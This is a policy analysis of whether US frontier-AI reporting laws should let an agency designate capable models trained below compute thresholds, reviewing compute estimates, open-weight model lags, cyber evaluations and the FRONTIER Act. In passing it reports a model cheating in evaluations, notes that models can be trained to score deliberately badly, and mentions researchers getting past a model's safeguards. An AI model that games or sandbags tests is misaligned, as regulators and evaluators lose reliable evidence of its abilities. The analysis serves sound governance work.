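# Designating AI models below the compute threshold for frontier reporting duties

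## Compute thresholds, reporting duties and what designation adds

Laws on frontier AI apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Most of these laws cover a model if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and ten times higher, 10^26, in California's and New York's laws.

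A compute threshold will sometimes leave out a model that is as capable as the ones above it. A law can address this by letting the responsible agency designate the model, which means bringing it under the law by name after reviewing evidence of its capabilities. The European Commission has this power, while the California and New York laws contain nothing like it, as Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Whether a US federal reporting law should include this power is still an open question.

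### What the number counts

An operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as an addition, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Statutes often use the term FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that most AI training uses. Sexton compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would need a year to perform 10^26 operations.

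Legislators like training compute as a measure partly because developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. With so much money at stake, they do this before training starts, using the model's design and the amount of training data. They therefore know in advance whether the law will apply, and the government can ask for precautions, such as security against theft, during training.

Compute is also hard to dispute, because cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing and an outsider can check a developer's total without seeing the model's design or data. However, the industry has no standard method for counting it. The EU includes the compute used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and for generating synthetic data, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. The difference is too small to matter for most models, but it could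 determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it.

A high threshold also leaves small developers alone without a separate exemption, because reaching it costs more than a university lab would spend unintentionally. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using optimistic 2024 rental rates and leaving out staff.

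### Why compute is only a proxy

Legislators care about risk, which is linked to compute only indirectly, in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, along fairly smooth curves known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more ability at real tasks, though sometimes in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until the skill appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. More ability tends to mean more risk, but risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

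Compute also becomes a worse proxy over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, an ability that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a quicker route. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it as a way to get comparable ability with much less compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue from a theoretical model that each extra unit of compute adds less ability than the last, so developers with small budgets end up close behind the leaders.

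Compute used after training also matters. A trained model often does better if it can reason at length, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations but might take only 10^24 with enough compute after training.

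Researchers disagree about how closely training compute tracks capability and risk. In 2024 Heim and Koessler doubted that improvements made after the main training run would let a model skip whole generations, and they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Ansari, writing in September 2026, calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Yet all three would use a compute threshold as a first screen, followed by something more precise.

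### What a covered developer has to report

A reporting duty is a legal duty to tell the government or the public about a model, its tests or its safety incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to build the model or release it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July of that year, has a fairly full set of such duties:

- A published safety framework, in which the developer explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about that, and how it protects the model from theft.
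- A public report on each new or substantially changed model, on or before release, with its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk.
- Incident reports. The developer has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about events such as theft of the model or loss of control over it, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
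- A confidential summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from the developer's own internal use of its models.

The framework and the quarterly summaries are required only of large developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The model reports and incident reports are required of every frontier developer, meaning any company that has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day, but the duties are still much lighter than a licence or a ban, which makes mistakes about coverage less harmful. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that the cruder the test for coverage, the less burdensome the resulting duties should be.

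### The two errors and three remedies

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models or cover harmless ones. Successive drafts of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed the first error and then the second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the drafts. The May 2024 version covered models above 10^26 operations. To catch capable models that used little compute, it also covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. After complaints from industry, the legislature dropped the performance clause and added a cost floor to exempt cheaper models, so the final bill covered a model only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million.

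If the compute threshold stays fixed, the problem of covering too many models will grow over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected more than 200 by 2030, up from 10 by 2026. Many of those models will presumably be unremarkable by then. Their developers will know that the law covers them and will have good reason to complain, whereas the agency receives no report on a model the threshold misses and may learn of it only through outside tests or after something has gone wrong.

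There are three ways to reach a missed model, and the simplest is to lower the threshold. In the 2028 forecast, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would raise the count from 81 models to 165. The agency would take in 84 more models to catch what may be a handful, and could still miss a well-distilled one below the new threshold. A numerical threshold also has to be updated constantly. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that threshold, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the measure eventually became useless.

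The law can also measure something other than training compute. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from June 2026, would have the Commerce Department set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation. A capability threshold targets what matters directly, but it loses nearly everything that made compute attractive. Evaluators have no standard method for measuring capability, and developers can train a model to score well, or deliberately badly, on a known test. A company also can't be sure before training whether the law will apply to it. If the law instead counted the compute used after training, coverage would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, a problem that *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* identifies.

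The remaining option is to keep the compute threshold and designate individual models below it. The threshold still sorts the great majority of models in advance and with little work, and the agency spends its effort on the few lower-compute models that may warrant reporting duties. Sexton wants a federal law that allows such designations in coordination with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The obvious weakness is that a designation can't give the early warning that a threshold gives, because evidence of capability comes after training, and often after release.

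### Rules for everyone, orders for one

In US law, changing the compute threshold is usually rulemaking, while designating an individual model is usually adjudication, a decision about a particular party based on facts specific to that party. In rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them, issues a final rule and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years.

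The classic illustration is a pair of Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver, which Harrington and Sheffner (2021) describe in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a Congressional Research Service report. In *Londoner* (1908), the city had taxed the residents of one district, and the Court held that they were entitled to an oral hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), two state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, and the Court held that no one was entitled to a hearing. The difference was that the *Londoner* taxpayers were few and "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds". A developer whose model an agency singles out is much more like those taxpayers than like Denver's property owners as a whole, so it has a good claim to know the case against it and to respond before the decision is final.

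Calling a designation an "adjudication" gives the developer few procedural rights by itself. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, has detailed hearing rules, but they apply only where another statute calls for them. Most agency decisions about individual parties are not covered by those rules, and for these the Act provides little beyond a presumption that courts can review the result and a few basics such as the right to a lawyer. Notice and a chance to respond have to come from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, the agency's own rules or the statute that creates the designation power, and courts may not add procedures of their own. If Congress wants a designated developer to have particular rights, it should write them into that statute.

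A designation may take the form of a rule instead of an order. The *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability", so a rule can have a single target. Harrington and Sheffner cite *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, in which a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency issue, without a trial-type hearing, a regulation that applied to one company, because many others had an interest in the outcome. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department designate covered models by regulation.

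Congress has to grant the power explicitly, whichever form it prefers. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* warns that authority to update a compute threshold might not let an agency consider anything except compute. An agency with only that authority probably couldn't designate a model based on its capabilities.

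### The five parts of a designation power

Powers to single out one firm, plant or model vary widely in subject and severity, but they all raise the same five questions. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, on emergency orders, contains a power of this general kind and shows what a complete set of answers looks like. It differs from a designation power because it reaches only developers the bill already covers, and it stops work, whereas a designation would require reports. The details here follow the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

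1. Who decides? Under section 8 it is the Secretary of Commerce. Other statutes use a board or a committee, which is slower and harder for one official to misuse.
2. On what evidence? One source is the private assessors that the largest developers must hire. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. For a model below the threshold no such assessor would be in place, and the agency would have to rely on its own tests, on outside researchers or on incidents.
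3. To what standard? The Secretary must find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. A preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order.
4. With what duties? The Secretary can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use. A reporting designation would bring only the duties in the rest of the law, and perhaps not all of those. If Congress added one to the FRONTIER Act and left the size tiers alone, a small company with a designated model would owe model reports and incident reports but no published framework.
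5. How does it end? A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Each order must state the conditions for its own withdrawal, and the Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. A reporting designation could reasonably last longer, since it costs the developer less, but the frontier moves quickly, and a model that matched the best in the year of its designation may be ordinary two years later.

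## Capable models trained below the threshold

Congress would need a designation power only if capable models are trained below the compute threshold. Some already have been, according to the usual method of estimating training compute, though even the strongest are some months behind the best models available.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers seldom publish a model's total training compute, but many publish enough to estimate it. The standard formula multiplies 6 by the number of active parameters and by the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the operations needed per active parameter for each token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software corrects the model. The formula counts only active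 parameters because many recent models use a small part of the network for each token.

The best-known example is now two years old. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold and a third of the EU's 10^25. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the best proprietary models when it came out.

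The same sum works for Kimi K2, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2025. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, so about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI has published estimates for many other models, next to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number:

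| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
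| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Grok 4 was six months old when Kimi K2.5 was released, and each score has a margin of error of several points. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if the true figure were a quarter of the estimate, Grok 4 would still be above the 10^26 threshold and Kimi K2.5 far below it.

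GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, was also below 10^26 if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right. A US threshold at that level may therefore miss some leading American models as well as cheaper Chinese ones.

For the larger open-weight models of 2026, the formula gives a useful bound even without a token count. Kimi K3, from July, has 104 billion active parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It would pass 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion training tokens and 10^26 at about 160 trillion. Moonshot used roughly 16 trillion tokens for K2, so K3 is probably near or above the European threshold of 10^25. Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model in December 2026, has 55 billion active parameters and would need about 300 trillion tokens to pass 10^26. The formula leaves out any training after the main run, but if K3's main run took 10^25 operations, later training would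 have to take nine times as many to bring the total to 10^26.

### How capability rises without crossing the line

Better algorithms need fewer operations to produce the same ability, and a rule that counts operations can't capture this improvement. arxiviq reports in *Kimi K3* that Moonshot's methods became 2.5 times as efficient between K2 and K3, which came out a year apart.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from training that another company has already paid for. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The evidence about particular models is weaker. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, may be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source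 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers as a possible reason for K3's weak results at writing cyberattacks.

The EU's rule captures a small part of this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, but generating the data takes relatively little compute. A teacher model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, which is 1/500 of 10^26. Training the teacher takes much more, and it isn't clear that the rule's wording, quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, covers that compute.

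Developers also keep training a model after the main run. This post-training increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever led to success. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". In July, GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 in government tests of cyber capability. By September, CAISI had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

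The EU counts this kind of training, but the formula omits it, so an agency relying on the formula would give GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the same figure. California's SB 1047 set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for later training, but it applied only to models the bill already covered.

The remaining route is to spend more compute when using the model, which training compute doesn't include. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes open-weight models before K3 as improving mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while their size stayed at around a trillion total parameters. These models are also cheap to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that one attempt of 100 million tokens at a long cyberattack exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and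 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a user could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model.

### The lag on general tests

Researchers have mostly compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. The results give legislators a reasonable guide to models below the threshold, because every open-weight model in the table above is below both the European and the American thresholds. But they leave out small closed models such as GPT-5.4 mini, some of which may also be below the threshold.

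In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. By May 2026 it put the lag at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka's estimate of 3 December 2026 used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. By then the best closed model had reached 368.

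Tests by CAISI (2026) produce longer lags. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public. CAISI combined the results using a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was similar in ability to GPT-5, a US model that was then eight months old.

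DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worse. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks more broadly and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

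If that ratio applies to Raschka's figure, the best open-weight model is now about three months behind on public tests and perhaps six months behind on private ones. The six-month estimate fits CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model released six months earlier.

No open-weight model matches the current best, but several match models that were the best within the past year. If a law let the agency designate any model as capable as *some* model above the threshold, Kimi K2.5 would probably have qualified in January 2026 by comparison with Grok 4. If the law required parity with the current frontier, the agency might never find a model to designate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip catch up to the frontier within a year.

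### Cyber and biological capability

Reporting laws mainly address catastrophic misuse, and general scores are only a rough guide to that risk. The cyber evidence is the most detailed. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, using its own tests, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

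*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better a month later. It completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The assessment also included ExploitBench, in which a model tries to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

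Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, something Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to do well in April. Using simple techniques, they also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells competing models, but the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 independently and was also impressed. The model completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes as Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

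Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index. That lag is longer than on general public tests, but an agency should probably care more about what the model can do than about its rank. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes developers had published but users hadn't yet received. They got working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

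The biological evidence is much weaker, and these evaluations don't provide an estimate of the lag in months. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions but scored only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the US models did, and in more detail, which is evidence about its safeguards but little evidence about its knowledge. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a general science test that covers biology, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from helping someone make a pathogen. An agency would need better tests to designate a model on biological grounds.

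### What test results are worth as evidence

Public benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to obtain and the easiest to inflate. Benchmark questions circulate online and end up in training data, a problem called contamination, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

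A benchmark is also informative only for a while. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark belongs to a particular era and that measuring every model with a single set is a mistake. On one high-school mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test can no longer separate the two models. Very hard tests have the opposite problem. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long cyberattack tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models solved some of the tasks within a few months, and Kimi K3 has since done so too. The earlier zeros would have given an agency little warning of this progress.

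The agency's own tests are better evidence, but they tend to underrate a model. Evaluators have to adjust prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. UK AISI did little of this for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10%. An outside hosting company may also run a model badly, so CAISI downloads the weights, runs them on its own servers and checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's results. CAISI had fewer options for testing Kimi K3 because the weights weren't yet public, and it based its overall cyber estimate for that model on ExploitBench alone.

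Private tests can also overrate a model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 got some correct answers by cheating in separate evaluations by Irregular. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached an answer as well as whether it is right. A success that passes both checks is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right way to ask.

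CAISI has worked quickly enough for its tests to inform a designation. Its reports came about three weeks after the release of GLM-5.2, one week after the launch of Kimi K3 and five weeks after the announcement of GLM-5.3. Only the K3 report, which was preliminary, appeared before the developer's planned date for releasing the weights. Once the weights are out, a designation can still require the developer to report on the model, but the developer can't recall the copies.

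Incidents would be the most persuasive evidence, since they show what people have done with a model, but investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. Anyone can run an open-weight model on a private computer where no one monitors its use, and the House committee found that much of the use of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy is hard to track.

Models that a company keeps for its own use are even harder to assess. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in the published comparisons earlier with private models. If so, the true frontier is further ahead than these lags suggest. If a company kept a capable sub-threshold model to itself, CAISI couldn't download it and outside researchers couldn't test it. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries of internal use wouldn't help either if the company had never trained a model above the threshold.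 The agency would probably learn about the model only from the company, from an employee who came forward, or after an incident.

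## US bills and state laws that fix coverage by compute

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would give the Commerce Department no power over a model below the bill's compute threshold, even if an employee provided proof of what the model could do. Almost everything in the bill depends on one definition, which sets that threshold and allows no exceptions. The California and New York laws that the bill would displace use the same threshold. Some other federal proposals base coverage on capability instead, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

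### What the FRONTIER Act counts

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many tasks. A model built only to design proteins would therefore probably fall outside the bill, however much compute went into it. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), used the same threshold but would also have covered specialized models for biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber operations.

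The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. It would therefore include the extra training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which the standard formula leaves out. The definition doesn't mention the compute that a teacher model uses to write training data, so a company that distilled a stronger model would probably count only its own training. The definition also leaves out the compute used to run the finished model.

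Above the threshold, the bill sorts companies into three tiers by size. Each tier keeps the duties of the one before it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration with Commerce, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
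| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed private assessor, with a report at least every six months |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, puts about five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. An earlier post by the same author criticized the bill's predecessor, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June. That draft used revenue alone, so a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without taking on any duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a laboratory would at least have to provide model and incident reports, but it would stay in the bottom tier. The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that had spent $10 billion and earned $40 million would not have to publish a safety framework.

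### A covered company's smaller models

A company that trains one model above the threshold doesn't have to report on its models below it. A model report is due only when the developer releases a frontier model, and an incident report only when an incident involves one. The framework and the quarterly summaries also cover only frontier models. If GPT-5 was trained with less than 10^26 operations, as Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI would have owed no report on it, even if the company had trained other models above the threshold.

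The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" also depends on the threshold. It covers a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A model below the threshold therefore can't pose a catastrophic risk under the bill, however much harm it causes.

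The bill requires the Commerce Department to set up a confidential channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of an incident covers only frontier models. Someone who found that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations was helping people make a nerve agent could still write to the department, but the bill wouldn't require the developer to answer any questions about it.

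Emergency orders under section 8 also apply only to frontier models, with one exception for distillation. Once Commerce has suspended or restricted a model, the order also covers later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, weights or internal representations, even if they are far below the threshold. The order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it wouldn't apply to an unrelated company that distilled the model on its own. The exception stops a developer from evading an order by training a smaller copy, but it doesn't cover a dangerous small model distilled from one that Commerce hasn't suspended or restricted.

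Section 8 is also the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit doesn't apply to models below the compute threshold, so the government would receive no reports about them but would be freer to use any other powers it has to restrict them.

### A threshold that can only rise

The sponsors expect the compute, revenue and spending thresholds to go out of date. Section 3(f) lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise them by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish the result.

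Under the same subsection, each threshold should cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the others. In setting it, the Under Secretary must consider inflation, training costs, and advances in hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, since more ordinary models will pass it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since models will need fewer operations to gain dangerous abilities. But the Under Secretary can only raise the threshold, so an official who thought the effect of better algorithms mattered more could only leave it unchanged.

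The bill's instruction to cover risky models has little effect. The bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so no model below the threshold presents such a risk as defined. Any threshold would therefore cover all the "catastrophic" models, and the Under Secretary's only real task would be to remove harmless ones. A court might read "catastrophic risk" more loosely here, but the Under Secretary would still have no power to lower the threshold.

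Suppose that in three years the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 operations because many unremarkable models had passed 10^26. By then, better algorithms might have cut the compute needed for an ability that now takes 10^26 operations to about 6 × 10^24. A model trained with that much compute would be 160 times below the new threshold, but only 16 times below the old one.

It's unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase. The Under Secretary has the power to increase the threshold specified in the definition, which is 10^26. After raising it to 10^27, the Under Secretary could argue that lowering it to 5 × 10^26 is still an increase over the original number. But the regular review covers only whether an increase is warranted, and a company that the reversal brought back under the law would have a good argument against it. A new threshold also couldn't take effect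 until at least 180 days after the final rule.

### Whether the states could cover what the bill leaves out

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about frontier risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Unlike the rest of the bill, section 9 refers to any "AI model" and to developers of every size. So at first sight, it would stop states from requiring reports even on small models that the bill's federal rules do not cover.

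The definitions suggest a narrower reading in two of the three areas, transparency and auditing. Those provisions cover only rules about catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as coming only from frontier models. A state law requiring the developer of a sub-threshold model to publish its safety tests would probably survive.

The incident reporting provision is broader. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and uses the phrase "catastrophic harm", which the bill doesn't define. It would probably preempt a state rule on incidents involving models below the threshold. On this reading, a state could require a small developer to publish its test results but not to report the theft of its model.

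Developers would have an argument against the transparency rules too. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters presents the bill as a uniform alternative to fifty sets of state rules. A court that gave weight to that purpose might decide that Congress chose the words "AI model" deliberately.

Under either reading, states could still act indirectly by regulating the businesses that use a model, protecting minors, setting conditions for their own purchases and enforcing laws that don't single out AI developers. For a foreign open-weight model, the local businesses that run it may be the only parties a state can easily regulate. But a hospital or bank running the model usually can't tell the state how the developer trained it or give the results of the developer's own tests.

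### How California and New York settled the same question

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model closely follows SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) reports that the legislature narrowed the bill in several ways to answer its opponents. One amendment excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Another removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

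Instead, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department could recommend a capability test or a lower threshold, but lawmakers would have to pass a new law to adopt it. Similarly, the 2024 Senate bill would have had the Commerce Secretary make recommendations to Congress at least every two years. Both arrangements keep decisions about coverage with elected lawmakers, but they are far too slow for designating a single model, since the open-weight models in the previous section were often only months behind the frontier. The department's advice may still have influence outside California. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

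SB 53's only other provision on sub-threshold models encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other foundation models. The provision doesn't cover companies that have never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The clause applied automatically, without an agency having to designate the model. But someone would still have to know where the training data came from, and outside researchers could only suggest that GLM-5.2 was a distillation. The clause would also have missed a model whose ability came from better algorithms rather than distillation.

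Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments brought its definitions close to California's, which have no distillation clause, so the clause is more useful as an example for drafters than as a practical way to cover small models.

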